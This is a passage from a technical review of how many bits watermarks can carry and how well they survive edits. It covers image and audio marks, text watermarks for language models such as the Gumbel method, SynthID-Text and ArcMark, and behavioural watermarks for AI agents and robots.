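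By the data-processing inequality, no detector can recover a mark that leaves no trace in what the converter keeps. Timbre's mark can sometimes leave such a trace. When Wen and colleagues trained a speech generator on recordings with this mark, the new speech also carried it, with nearly all bits correct, apparently because the generator had learned the mark as part of the voice. The mark did not survive generators that used a marked recording only as a sample to imitate.

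### SynthID-Image

Google has used its image mark on more than ten billion images and video frames, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). The marking network works on the finished picture, so one system can serve every image generator the company has now or builds later. As with AudioSeal, Google trained the network together with its detector while a program applied random edits. The training aims for the mark to survive those edits on average, within a limit on visible change. Gowal and colleagues regard training for the worst case as largely unsolved, and aim instead to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to carry out at scale.

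The detector gives one score for whether the mark is present and a separate score for each payload bit. Many other systems have only the bits, and detect a mark by counting how many match a known code. The separate presence score lets Google recognise a marked picture without knowing its payload.

To set the threshold, the developers compare a picture's score with the scores of many pictures that they know to be unmarked. If n is the number of known pictures and k of them score at least as high, the evidence against "unmarked" is

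p = (k + 1)/(n + 1)

The method does not assume a normal distribution, but its p-value can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of unmarked pictures used. Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most one in a million therefore takes about a million unmarked pictures.

The developers relied mainly on human raters to judge how visible the marks were, because computed measures such as PSNR missed obvious flaws. They collected 10,000 ratings for each system they compared, from people who looked for flaws in marked and unmarked pictures.

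The published results are for SynthID-O, a version for outside partners that puts 136 bits in a picture of 512 × 512 pixels. Gowal and colleagues tested it on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of edit, at an average false-positive rate of 0.1% under the harshest settings. Combinations of edits did the most damage:

| SynthID-O | No edit | Combined edits, random strength | Combined edits, harshest strength |
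|---|---|---|---|
| Marked pictures caught by the presence score | 100% | 99.96% | 98.06% |
| Marked pictures caught by matching a known payload | 100% | 99.9% | 92% |
| Payload bits read correctly | 100% | 99.12% | 89.46% |
| Most bits an ideal code could still deliver | 136 | 126 | 70 |

The last row applies the capacity formula for random flips to the row above it, assuming that every bit in every picture is equally likely to flip. In this system, the harshest edits remove about half of the payload capacity but still allow a yes-or-no answer for 98 pictures in 100.

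Reading all 136 bits without error is harder still. If errors were spread evenly, it would work for about 30% of pictures after random edits and about one in four million after the harshest. Real errors probably cluster in the worst-hit pictures, so more messages would be read correctly. Gowal and colleagues measured the error rates without error correction, which would take up some of the 136 bits. With evenly spread errors, an ideal code could still carry about 70 bits after the harshest edits, more than enough to identify one of a billion users, but no practical code of this length reaches that limit.

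A larger payload can deliver less information. Video Seal 1.0, an open system from Meta, embeds 256 bits in an image. Under the same harshest edits, it recovered 60.5% of them correctly, which leaves capacity for about 8 bits.

### Room that image marks leave unused

Most published image marks carry between 100 and 256 bits. In *We Can Hide More Bits*, Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) asked how close that is to the limit. They set aside the Gelfand–Pinsker formula because it requires the true probability of every natural image, which nobody knows, and instead counted the acceptable marked images. Each message needs its own marked image, so the number of acceptable images limits the number of messages.

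A colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 colour values, each with 256 levels. That makes 1.57 million bits if any picture at all is acceptable. Next comes the quality limit. A PSNR of 42 decibels, a common standard for an invisible mark, allows a typical change of about two levels per value. All the pictures within this distance of the original form a ball in a space of 196,608 dimensions, and the ball's volume is nearly equal to the number of pictures in it. For a ball this size, the count comes to about

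½ log₂(2πe·D1)

bits per colour value, where D1 is the permitted average squared change. At 42 decibels D1 is 4.1, which gives 3.06 bits per value and 602,000 bits per picture. At 45 decibels the total is about 500,000.

This assumes a plain grey original. A picture with many pure black or white values can carry fewer bits, because those values can move in only one direction, but the loss is at most one bit per value. Petrov and colleagues also subtract about 10,000 bits so that marked versions of different originals can't be identical.

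Finally, they required the images to remain distinct after an edit such as a crop, a rotation or a simplified form of JPEG compression. They estimated the lost capacity in two ways on 16 × 16 pixel images and scaled up the results. The first method, a rule of thumb that can err in either direction, gives an estimate of almost 100,000 bits remaining after the harshest crop, while the second, which is deliberately pessimistic, gives 904.

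| 256 × 256 colour picture | Bits |
|---|---|
| Quality limit only, 42 decibels | 602,000 |
| Simple hand-made code on a grey picture, no edits | 456,509 |
| Harshest crop, rule of thumb | almost 100,000 |
| Strong JPEG compression, pessimistic estimate | 26,273 |
| Harshest crop, pessimistic estimate | 904 |
| Chunky Seal | 1,024 |
| Video Seal | 256 |

The quality limit is about 2,400 times Video Seal's capacity. To check whether the marking networks caused this gap, Petrov and colleagues first retrained Video Seal on a single grey picture, with no edits to survive and only squared error to minimise. It carried 512 bits but failed at 1,024, where it got about 90% of the bits right. A far simpler network, with one layer for marking and one for reading, carried 2,048. The hand-made code carried 456,509 bits at 42 decibels. It changes each colour value by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 levels, so that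 each value stores one of five digits.

So the network's design leaves most of the available capacity unused when the task is easy. But the experiment doesn't show how much a robust code could carry, because a change of one level is enough to turn one digit of the hand-made code into another. Chunky Seal, a much larger version of Video Seal, is better evidence of that. It carries 1,024 bits, and on average 99.15% of them are correct after a range of edits, compared with 99.31% for the 256-bit original. Allowing for error correction, that is still about four times the payload. But the marking network is about 90 times larger, and the mark scores more than four times worse on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference. The edits were also fairly mild, with crops that kept at least 77% of the picture.

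At least a factor of four therefore comes from weak codes, or from networks too small to learn better ones. How much of the rest comes from cropping depends on which estimate is closer to the truth. If the rule of thumb is right, surviving the harshest crop reduces capacity by only a factor of 6, and Video Seal falls short of what remains by a factor of nearly 400. If the pessimistic estimate is right, the crop reduces capacity by a factor of almost 700, and Video Seal falls short by a factor of only 3.5. Petrov and colleagues think the rule of thumb is much closer and attribute the shortfall to the networks. Their experiments support this for unedited pictures, but the question is still open for edited ones.

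Both estimates also assume a weak attack, in which the attacker makes one edit that the designer knows in advance and the only noise comes from rounding colour values. The classical formula gives a rough idea of what more noise would do. For a mark at 45 decibels, the quality limit alone allows 500,000 bits. If an attacker adds noise with ten times the mark's squared error, which still leaves a PSNR of about 35 decibels, the ceiling falls to about 13,500 bits. At a hundred times, when the picture looks grainy, it falls to about 1,400. The noise therefore lowers the ceiling by a factor of between 37 and 350, not counting any loss from cropping.

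Attackers with their own generative models can reverse the signal of some image watermarks rather than erase it. In *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026) tested marks that a diffusion model builds into a picture as it generates it, using an attack that needs no access to that model's weights. For four of the marks, the detector's AUC fell below 0.1. AUC is the chance that a marked picture scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.1 means that attacked pictures usually scored lower than unmarked ones. Zhu and colleagues' own detector therefore treats unusually low scores as suspicious as well as high ones.

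## How many bits generated text can hold

An audio recording can hold a hidden mark because listeners don't notice when a sample changes from 10,412 to 10,415. In text, each token comes from a fixed list, and swapping one for another changes the text itself. A mark can therefore be hidden only where the model is free to choose between words.

Entropy measures that freedom, so it also limits the payload. *Distributional Information Embedding* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a long text whose tokens are independent draws from one distribution. If the mark must leave that distribution unchanged, the payload cannot exceed the distribution's entropy, H bits per token. This is because a text of T tokens has only about 2^(TH) versions that the model is at all likely to write, and under any one key, each message needs its own version. A mark that may distort the distribution can carry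 more, because it can make the token probabilities more even.

Ordinary prose can hold at most a few bits per token. *ArcMark* (Gilani, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) reports the perplexity of 300-token news texts. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would make each token as surprising as it was. It averaged 5.4 for Llama3-8B and 3.9 for Qwen3-8B, so the entropy is at most about 2.4 and 2.0 bits per token, respectively. Ten seconds of speech contain roughly 25 words, or 33 tokens, so the transcript could hold about 80 bits if nobody edited it. For the recording itself, at 16,000 samples per second, the Gaussian formula gives 80,000 bits, even if an attacker changes it as much as the watermarker did.

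### Letting a keyed number pick the word

Unlike the green-list method, a distribution-preserving mark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over all keys. The best-known example is the Gumbel method, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed while working at OpenAI. For each token:

1. The model gives every candidate token i its usual probability pᵢ.
2. A function turns the key, the last few tokens and the candidate into a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 that looks random.
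3. The program calculates rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) for every candidate and outputs the token with the highest result.

Suppose "sofa" has a probability of 0.7 and "couch" 0.3, and the key assigns them the numbers 0.5 and 0.9. Raising each number to the power 1/pᵢ gives 0.37 and 0.70, so the program writes "couch". An unlikely token needs a number close to 1 to be chosen, and the exponent ensures that each token is chosen with exactly its own probability. This works because −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate pᵢ. The token with the highest result has the shortest wait, and when the rates add up to 1, event i comes first with probability pᵢ.

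The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. It recalculates r for each token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). In unmarked text, r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score averages 1 per token. In marked text, r tends to be closer to 1. The average score is 1.5 when the model chose between two equally likely tokens, but still 1 when the model was certain, because that token would have been chosen whatever its r.

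SynthID-Text, Google's text watermark, replaces the single comparison with a tournament. The program draws many candidates from the model's own distribution and pairs them off. A likely word can enter several times. In each round, a keyed function scores the candidates, the higher-scoring one in each pair advances, and a coin toss settles ties. The winner becomes the next token. The detector later averages the scores of the tokens in the text. When candidates compete in pairs, this method also preserves the model's distribution on average.

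A method that preserves the next-token distribution on average over keys can still change it under a single key. With one fixed key, the Gumbel method always picks the same token after the same words, so a user who repeats a prompt gets the same reply. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *SimpleMark* that some deviation of this kind is unavoidable. If the next-token distribution stayed the same for every key and message, the text would be independent of both, and the payload would be zero.

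Kim and colleagues also measured the deviation for two distribution-preserving marks, ArcMark and BiMark. For each of ten prompts, they drew the next token 10,000 times with the mark and 10,000 times without it, then calculated the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. The distance was 0.46 to 0.57 for ArcMark and 0.51 to 0.65 for BiMark, where 1 means no overlap. An outsider who can sample one prompt repeatedly under one key can therefore detect the mark without the key. Kim and colleagues' own method, SimpleMark, keeps the distance below a chosen budget, such as 0.05, for every key. They tested the smallest budgets on longer texts of 500 to 1,000 tokens.

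### A message for a reader who cannot see the options

A payload is harder to carry than a yes-or-no signal because the marker and the detector each have only part of the information. In the model that Gilani and colleagues use, the marker receives the next-token distribution Q just before it has to choose a token. Later distributions are not available yet because they depend on words still to be written. The detector has the text and the key but not Q. Whatever the message, the mark has to preserve Q on average over keys. To get an exact formula, Gilani and colleagues also assume that the distributions at different positions are independent draws from one source, which is not true of real text.

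Under these assumptions the capacity is the largest value of

I(W; X), where X = x(W, Q) and Pr(x(W, q) = x) = q(x) for every token x and distribution q

W is an instruction that the marker fixes before the options are known, such as "take whichever option comes first in this ranking". The function x(W, Q) gives the token that the instruction selects once the options are known. Under the second condition, the instructions together must give every token its natural probability.

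To prove that no scheme can do better, take any scheme with vanishing errors. At each step, let W contain the message, the key material so far, the earlier tokens and any private coin tosses by the marker. The token then depends only on W and Q. By Fano's inequality, the text and the key together must carry nearly all the information in the message. The key alone is independent of the message, so the tokens must supply this information, and each can add at most I(W; X).

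The other half of the proof builds a scheme on a circle. The message determines a point, the key rotates it by a random amount, and the rotated point determines W. Every rotation is equally likely, so W, and therefore the text, has the same distribution for every message. The detector uses the key to undo the rotation, which leaves the full I(W; X) available for the message, and standard random codes can approach that rate.

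Gilani and colleagues calculate the capacity for one artificial source. At each step, the model gives probability 1/2 to each of two tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of N. The choice between them has 1 bit of entropy, but the detector is not given the pair.

With N = 3, the possible pairs are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The instruction "take the lower number" produces 1, 1 and 2, and "take the higher number" produces 2, 3 and 3. If the marker uses both equally often, each token in a pair keeps its 50% probability. The three tokens are then equally common, so the output's entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Under either instruction, one token has a probability of 2/3 and another 1/3, which leaves 0.918 bits of entropy. The difference, 0.667 bits, is the capacity. No instruction can leave less than 0.918 bits, because no token appears in more than two of the three pairs.

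The same strategy is optimal for any N: rank the whole vocabulary, then take either the first or the last of the two options. With M = N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, the capacity is

log₂ N + Σ (t/M) log₂(t/M), summed over t from 1 to N − 1

As the vocabulary grows, the payload capacity falls towards 1 − 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.279 bits per token. At that rate, a 32-bit payload needs at least 115 tokens, although 32 tokens already contain 32 bits of entropy.

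The detector can't recover the other 0.72 bits because it sees only the winning token. If it also saw the losing token, it could identify the instruction with certainty. When the winning token is a tenth of the way down the ranking, nine-tenths of the vocabulary ranks below it and one-tenth above. There is therefore a 90% chance that the instruction was "take the first", which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A token from the middle of the ranking is equally likely under either instruction, so it gives no information about which was used. All positions are equally common, and the average uncertainty across them is 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits.

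For yes-or-no detection, the divergence between marked and unmarked values of r is also 0.279 bits when the Gumbel method chooses between two equally likely tokens.

### Knowing the options, or knowing the future

One way to recover the missing bits is to give the detector the model's output distribution. *Distributional Information Embedding* describes a scheme that reaches the entropy ceiling. The scheme lists the texts the model is likely to write, along with an equal number of key sequences, and matches them so that any text and key sequence together identify one message. As Gilani and colleagues point out, a decoder can use such a list only if it effectively has access to the model's output distribution.

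A detector can get that knowledge by rerunning the model on the same prompt, as SimpleMark's main decoder does. But a company that finds a suspicious text online rarely has the prompt. Even if it does, an edited word can change the model's distributions for the words that follow.

The marker can also recover bits by looking ahead. Guo, Kann and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking*, study a marker that has the distributions for a whole block of tokens before it chooses any token. The capacity is then Gelfand and Pinsker's I(U; X) − I(U; S), where S is the next-token distributions. The marked text must stay close to the model's natural distribution, and the difference must vanish as blocks get longer.

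In the two-token example, Guo and colleagues split the vocabulary into two halves, one for 0 and the other for 1. At about half of the positions, the two options lie in different halves, and the marker can choose the bit. At the others, both options lie in the same half, and the bit is stuck, like a defective cell in the computer memory that Keshet and colleagues describe. A marker that knows in advance where the stuck bits are can pick a codeword that fits them and use all the free positions, which gives 0.5 bits per token. Without that knowledge, a marker using the same split would get a quarter of the bits wrong and carry only 0.19 bits per token.

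If the marker splits a large vocabulary more finely, into k equal groups, the formula gives 1 − 1/k bits, which approaches the full bit as k grows. Complete foresight would therefore make up for everything the detector doesn't know, as it does when writing on dirty paper. A crude way to get this foresight from any model is to generate whole texts until the keyed fingerprint of one matches the message. But a 32-bit payload would take about four billion attempts, and changing one word would destroy the message.

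Diffusion language models make some foresight practical because they work on many positions at once instead of writing strictly from left to right. Guo and colleagues tested their method on one such model, LLaDA-8B, with 50 news prompts and two blocks of eight tokens. The method embedded 0.375 bits per token, with fewer than 10% of the bits wrong, in text with about 0.5 bits of entropy per token. The entropy was this low because the program kept only 20 candidate sequences for each block.

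The 16 tokens held six bits, and the decoder had to know the candidate sequences and their probabilities. The amount of calculation grows exponentially with length. The two-token example needs as many secret key bits as payload bits to keep the mark hidden.

All these payloads grow in proportion to the length of the text, which is possible only because the marker knows the model's distribution exactly. In classical steganography, which hides messages in innocent-looking files, the hider usually lacks that knowledge. Suppose someone hides a message in a photograph by altering a fraction β of its n pixels, without knowing precisely the statistics of natural photographs. The statistical evidence available to a watcher grows as β² per pixel, or nβ² in total. To keep the total constant, β has to shrink as 1/√n, so the payload grows only as √n, and a picture with 100 times as many pixels can safely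 hold only ten times as much.

This is the square-root law. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* argues that it holds for single files and tests it on three real hiding methods. *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010) specifies that the law applies when the hider has imperfect knowledge and the detector has perfect knowledge.

A hider who knows the distribution can exceed the law's limit. The survey *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) describes a method in which the hider runs the secret message through the decompressor of an ideal compression program for such files, producing a natural-looking file. The receiver compresses the file to recover the message. Wang and Moulin's *Perfectly Secure Steganography* shows that a perfectly hidden message can have a positive capacity per symbol, and that for some simple sources secrecy does not reduce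 capacity. A company that marks its own model's output as it is generated knows the distribution, while a program that marks finished text by swapping synonyms is closer to the photographer's position. The law applies only to messages whose existence has to stay secret, so a company that announces its mark can also exceed the limit.

### ArcMark on real models

ArcMark is a working scheme based on the circle from the capacity proof. For each token, it uses the key and the three preceding tokens to generate a random arrangement of the vocabulary around a circle, a random multiplier for the message, and a random rotation. Multiplying the message and rotating the result gives a point on the circle, and ArcMark favors tokens near that point. It sets the strength of this preference by solving an optimal-transport problem, which brings tokens and points as close together as possible while preserving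 the model's probabilities over all rotations.

Every token then gives some evidence about the whole message, whereas in BiMark each token counts as a vote on a single bit. The detector tries every possible message and picks the one whose points lie closest to the tokens it received. Gilani and colleagues prove that a version of this scheme reaches capacity in the two-token example. The computation needed for the search grows quickly with message length, and a four-byte message already has 4.3 billion possible values.

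The tests covered payloads of one to four bytes on Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, which continued news articles for up to 300 tokens. Each setting had 1,000 trials, or 500 for four bytes, and a message counted as correct only if every bit was right. In the attack, a translation program turned each sentence into French and back with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%. The table gives the percentage of two-byte messages that the detectors recovered.

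| Tokens | Llama3-8B: ArcMark | BiMark | ArcMark, 30% back-translated | Qwen3-8B: ArcMark | BiMark | ArcMark, 30% back-translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59.8 | 15.3 | 25.7 | 46.6 | 9.0 | 22.1 |
| 100 | 90.3 | 53.0 | 50.7 | 80.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 |
| 200 | 97.0 | 85.6 | 79.8 | 91.6 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| 300 | 97.6 | 94.2 | 90.4 | 93.7 | 83.1 | 83.4 |

With 10% of sentences back-translated, ArcMark recovered 95.5% of messages from 300 tokens of Llama3-8B's text and 88.6% from Qwen3-8B's. Back-translation hurt BiMark more. With 30% of sentences back-translated, BiMark recovered 77.1% of messages from Llama3-8B's text and 61.8% from Qwen3-8B's. ArcMark's lead grew with longer messages. For three-byte messages, ArcMark did better after the 30% attack than BiMark did without an attack, on all three models.

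Two bytes in 100 tokens is 0.16 bits per token, about 7% of what the entropy of Llama3-8B's text would allow. It is unclear how much of this gap a better code could close. The 0.279-bit figure applies to an artificial source, and Gilani and colleagues describe calculating the capacity for realistic distributions as a challenge for future work.

Accuracy also levels off as texts get longer, which the theory does not predict. On Llama3-8B, it was 97.7% at 250 tokens and 97.6% at 300. The remaining failures probably come from texts so predictable or repetitive that extra length barely helps. Back-translation is a mild test, since it leaves at least 70% of sentences unchanged on average and does not exploit how the mark works.

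### When there is little to choose

For predictable text, even the question "marked or not?" can be out of reach. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, derive the lowest possible rate of missed marks. If P(x) is the probability that the marked model writes text x, and α is the permitted false-positive rate, that rate is

Σ max(P(x) − α, 0), summed over all texts x

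A person might write any given text, including the model's most likely answer. To limit false accusations, the detector may accept that text under at most a fraction α of keys, so the text can contribute at most α to the total probability of detection.

Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital replies with exactly the same text, "Canberra", 97% of the time. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, any mark that preserves the model's output distribution will go undetected in at least 96.9% of replies. Longer text is also hard to mark if it is predictable. If a model recites a 300-token poem word for word 90% of the time, the mark will go undetected at least 89.9% of the time at the same false-positive rate. Allowing the mark to distort the output distribution lowers the minimum miss rate by no more than the distortion allowed, so a total variation distance of 0.05 lowers it by at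 most five percentage points.

The marker and detector can share ordinary random numbers, or the designer can tailor the distribution of those numbers to the model. The paper proves that the limit is the same either way, provided that the ordinary numbers are continuous or divide up in the right proportions. Tailoring the numbers does make the detector simpler. The best detector has to know the model's distribution when the numbers are ordinary, but it can follow a fixed rule when they are tailored. Under that rule, the random number points to one text or to none, and the detector checks whether that is the text it was given. These are mainly proofs that such schemes exist for whole texts, whereas a real system has to work token by token. The analysis includes neither a payload nor an attacker.

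Average entropy may not show how often only one next token is likely. In *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) therefore design single-token watermarks around the probability of the most likely token. When that probability reaches 100%, even the best detector does no better than chance at finding a watermark that preserves the model's output distribution.

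At each step, SimpleMark favors one of the 53 most likely tokens, but a cap stops it from multiplying that token's probability by more than 1,500. In Kim and colleagues' tests on reasoning problems, the cap applied to about 91% of tokens. With a total variation budget of 0.05, the cap applies only when the favored token's natural probability is below about 1 in 30,000.

Code has the same problem, and a badly placed token can also break a program. Gilani and colleagues gave the models 164 programming problems and estimated the share they would solve within five attempts. Llama3-8B solved 74.8% without a mark, 70.0% with ArcMark and 65.1% with BiMark. Qwen3-8B solved 78.5%, 79.7% and 76.9%, in the same order. Gilani and colleagues call the three conditions comparable, which is fair for ArcMark. BiMark's drop on Llama3-8B is about twice its standard error, so it may be real, but one such result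 among four comparisons is weak evidence. On question answering and code completion, the differences were small compared with the statistical error.

Kim and colleagues found that watermarking had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B's performance in school mathematics. The model solved 272 of 300 problems without a watermark and between 270 and 279 with one. On 198 graduate-level science questions, it got 110 right without a watermark. With an eight-bit payload, it got 109 right using ArcMark, 102 or 103 using the two versions of SimpleMark, and 94 using BiMark. The model attempted each problem only once, so chance could explain even the largest of these gaps.

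A clearer side effect is that ArcMark made longer texts more predictable, as measured by perplexity. After 50 tokens, Llama3-8B's text had a perplexity of 6.18 both with a two-byte ArcMark payload and without a mark. After 300 tokens, perplexity was 5.16 with the mark and 5.37 without it, a gap of more than two standard errors. The gap was slightly larger for three and four bytes. One likely cause is that ArcMark derives its random numbers from the three preceding tokens. When a phrase recurs, so do the random numbers, which push the model towards the same continuation and make long texts slightly more repetitive.

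## Marking what AI agents do

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses a series of actions, such as searching a website, calling a software tool or moving a robot's arm. Any text the agent writes can carry an ordinary text mark, but outsiders rarely see that text. If an agent buys a train ticket, the railway has a record of the purchase but not of the text that led to it. A behavioural watermark therefore puts the signal into the choice of actions. This choice also provides much of the room for a signal, since *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) finds that the model's tokens tend to be least predictable at the start of an action and become more predictable as the model fills in the details.

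An agent's actions still leave little room for provenance information. An agent may have a handful of sensible actions at each step, a strong reason to prefer one of them, and only a few dozen steps in a task. A language model writing text, by comparison, picks from a large vocabulary hundreds of times per page.

Suppose an agent chooses among four actions with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The choice has about 0.62 bits of entropy. As with text, a mark that preserves the probabilities cannot carry more than that on average. A 20-bit agent number therefore needs at least 33 such choices, with no allowance for errors or false positives. Keeping false alarms to one in a million takes about 20 more bits, which raises the minimum to 65 choices. Fully determined actions have zero entropy, so they cannot carry any of the mark, however many the agent takes.

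A mark can gain capacity by making unlikely actions more likely, but those actions can do harm. Suppose the green-list method, with the usual δ = 2, favours the three rare actions in the example. The agent then takes one of them 45% of the time instead of 10%. In an essay, the same shift would produce some odd words, but an agent that cancels the wrong booking has to continue from there, and the damage can grow with every step. *LoRo-Mark* (2026), in its review of earlier methods, describes schemes that choose only between equivalent ways of reaching the same result. This is safer but leaves fewer choices to mark.

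There is much less evidence on behavioural marks than on text and image marks. Google's developers tested their image mark on 10,000 photographs, while tests of behavioural marks typically use a dozen to a few hundred runs, in simulated homes, shops and social networks or in a robotics laboratory. Most of the payloads are 10 bits or less, and some marks carry no payload.

### Hiding a number in the choice of tool

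*Agent Guide* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the green-list idea to simulated social-media users with six possible behaviours, such as liking, sharing and commenting. In each round, a key and the round number determine which behaviours to favour, and the program raises their probabilities. The detector counts how often the agent chose a favoured behaviour. The reported z-scores correspond to 39 to 42 favoured choices in 50 rounds for marked agents and 25 to 30 for unmarked ones. This separates all 12 marked runs from all 12 unmarked runs, but 12 unmarked runs are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 20%. The mark has no payload, and the experiment tested neither task success nor removal.

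An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, later tested Agent Guide with three small models on three sets of tasks. Agent Guide's z-score stayed below the detection threshold of 2 in every case.

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMark*, add a payload and avoid the bias. Their method works as follows, with the four actions above as the example:

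1. The model writes down a probability for every available action.
2. The program splits these probabilities into groups of equally likely actions. The most likely action alone gets a weight of 0.85, the top two get 0.04, the top three 0.03 and all four 0.08.
3. A keyed random number picks one group according to these weights.
4. The next payload bits pick an action within the group.

Every action keeps its original probability. The second action, for instance, is chosen with probability 0.04/2 + 0.03/3 + 0.08/4 = 0.05. But 85% of the time the group has only one member, so the step carries no information. The average is about 0.25 bits per action, or 40% of the entropy, so a 20-bit number would take about 82 actions instead of the 33 needed if all the entropy were used.

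Each hidden bit records whether a keyed random selection of the payload's bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The detector solves these equations together, so it can recover the payload from any large enough set of surviving steps. Spare equations protect against false positives. In a simulation, random data passed the check 61% of the time with no spare equations and 0.4% of the time with eight.

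The table shows results for the DeepSeek-Chat model. The household tasks come from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and the tool tasks come from ToolBench, which uses real online services.

| Tasks | Bits per step | Bits per task | Success, no mark | Success, AgentMark | Success, green-list bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, standard | 1.19 | 25.5 | 89.5% | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Household, unfamiliar | 1.34 | 28.4 | 96.8% | 97.5% | 94.5% |
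| Online tools | 0.49 | 4.9 | 59.9% | 59.7% | 58.5% |

An average tool task cannot hold even an 8-bit number. A 20-bit number would need about four such tasks, or eight with a false-positive rate of one in a million. The detector would also have to know that the tasks all came from the same agent.

AgentMark had almost no effect on success. The loss from the biased mark is less certain than it appears in the table. Averaged across the six types of standard household task, success fell by only 3 points, and no single weighting of the types gives both the 89.5% and the 78.8%. Most of the loss came from tasks that involve two objects, where success fell from 78.5% to 60.6%. *TRACE* (2026) also found a loss of up to 8.1 points with a biased mark and none with its own distribution-preserving one.

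AgentMark preserves the probabilities that the model writes down, which may differ from how the agent would act if it weren't asked to list them. On the standard household tasks, an agent that chose its actions directly succeeded 83.1% of the time, about 6 percentage points less often than one that first listed probabilities. Asking for the list therefore seems to change the agent's behaviour more than the mark does.

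### Missing steps and invisible choices

The detector has to reproduce the random numbers behind each choice. Agent Guide derives them from the round number, so deleting one record makes the detector check every later action against the wrong numbers. If 5% of the records are missing, the first gap comes after about 20 steps on average, and the detector can't use the rest of the log.

An and colleagues instead derive the favoured actions from the three preceding actions. Each deletion then spoils at most four comparisons, so losing 5% of the steps spoils at most 20% of the evidence. Their mark, which also has no payload, reached z-scores between 2.5 and 11.4 where Agent Guide failed. But these scores required many actions. Their formula for the expected score implies at least 386 in the ToolBench test, where a single task allows at most six.

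AgentMark's random numbers depend on what the agent observed, so the detector needs those observations in their original wording. When Huang and colleagues had a model reword the observations without changing the facts, the detector recovered the right bits from only 17% of the marked steps. They have not tested attackers who adapt to the method.

*Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest test of altered logs. Its mark, AgentAnchor, carries an 8-bit owner number, enough for 256 owners. AgentAnchor sorts observations into four broad classes of meaning and derives its random numbers partly from these classes. Moderate rewording left the derived keys unchanged at about 91% of steps, but it still made single logs harder to trace. Each usable step carries one bit, and about 75% of steps are usable in household tasks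 and 59% in a simulated shop. The mark shifts the agent's probabilities by up to 0.58 bits of KL divergence per step, and Rahaman and colleagues do not claim that task success is unaffected. The table shows what their detector found in 50 household logs, tested individually and in groups of five.

| Change to the log | Single logs detected, of 50 | Single logs traced to the owner, of 50 | Groups traced to the owner, of 10 |
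|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 37 | 10 |
| Moderate rewording of observations | 44 | 23 | 10 |
| Heavy rewording of observations | 43 | 28 | 10 |
| 30% of actions replaced | 28 | 4 | 10 |
| Second half cut off | 33 | 4 | 10 |
| 30% of steps deleted | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| Steps in random order | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Actions renamed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session number removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pooling compensates for lost steps but not for lost context. The changes at the bottom of the table take little skill, and whoever runs the agent is well placed to make them. *TRACE* assumes such an opponent, a reseller who can read and rewrite the whole log.

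AgentAnchor and AgentMark also need a log that lists the probability of every available action. Text detectors usually lack this information about the alternatives, and an outsider won't have the log. An and colleagues cite a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms in which 82.8% exposed only the final actions. A shop's server records even less, since it may log the order but not the three other shops that the agent decided against.

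The ceiling is lower still if an observer sees only the effects of actions. If the three rarer actions in the four-action example look the same from outside, the observer can learn only whether the agent took the usual action. Each step then carries at most 0.47 bits, so the 20-bit number needs at least 43 actions instead of 33. The operator can lower the ceiling again by dropping unnecessary actions, reordering actions or having ordinary software reissue them. By the data-processing inequality, no detector can recover the information these changes remove.

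A forger can also learn to imitate the mark by studying marked logs. Rahaman and colleagues gave a simulated forger 200 marked logs and had it rewrite 50 unmarked ones. When the random numbers depended only on the broad meaning of recent observations, 41 forgeries passed as the owner's. Adding a fresh session number cut this to one. Forgeries succeeded again when the forger had already seen marked logs from the same sessions, so someone trustworthy has to issue and record the session numbers.

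### Reading a mark from a robot's movements

A robot's motor commands are numbers on a continuous scale, so small changes often do no harm. Many trained control programs, called policies, also add random noise to each command. In *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025) replace this noise with noise generated from a key and concentrated in a secret frequency band. Each command keeps its usual distribution, but successive commands become correlated.

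The detector works from video or motion tracking, which records the robot's movement but not its commands. Amir and colleagues call this the Physical Observation Gap. The camera and the robot run on different clocks, inertia and friction alter the signal, and the robot's ordinary movement is usually much stronger than the mark. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) avoids the gap by reading the commands directly, which an outsider with only a camera cannot do.

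To bridge the gap, the detector measures coherency, which is a correlation calculated separately at each frequency. If the robot's body responds to commands in a fixed, linear way, this response cancels out and the squared coherency is

S/(S + 1)

where S is the power of the mark divided by the power of everything else at that frequency. If the mark has a tenth of the power of the rest, the squared coherency is only 0.09, so the detector needs a long recording to tell it from chance.

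Detection took about 1,000 commands, or 50 seconds of movement for a real wheeled robot, and was near-perfect in most tests. The mark has no payload and caused no visible loss of performance. In simulations where the detector used the robot's onboard sensors instead of a camera, detection withstood the loss of 20% of the readings in two of three tasks.

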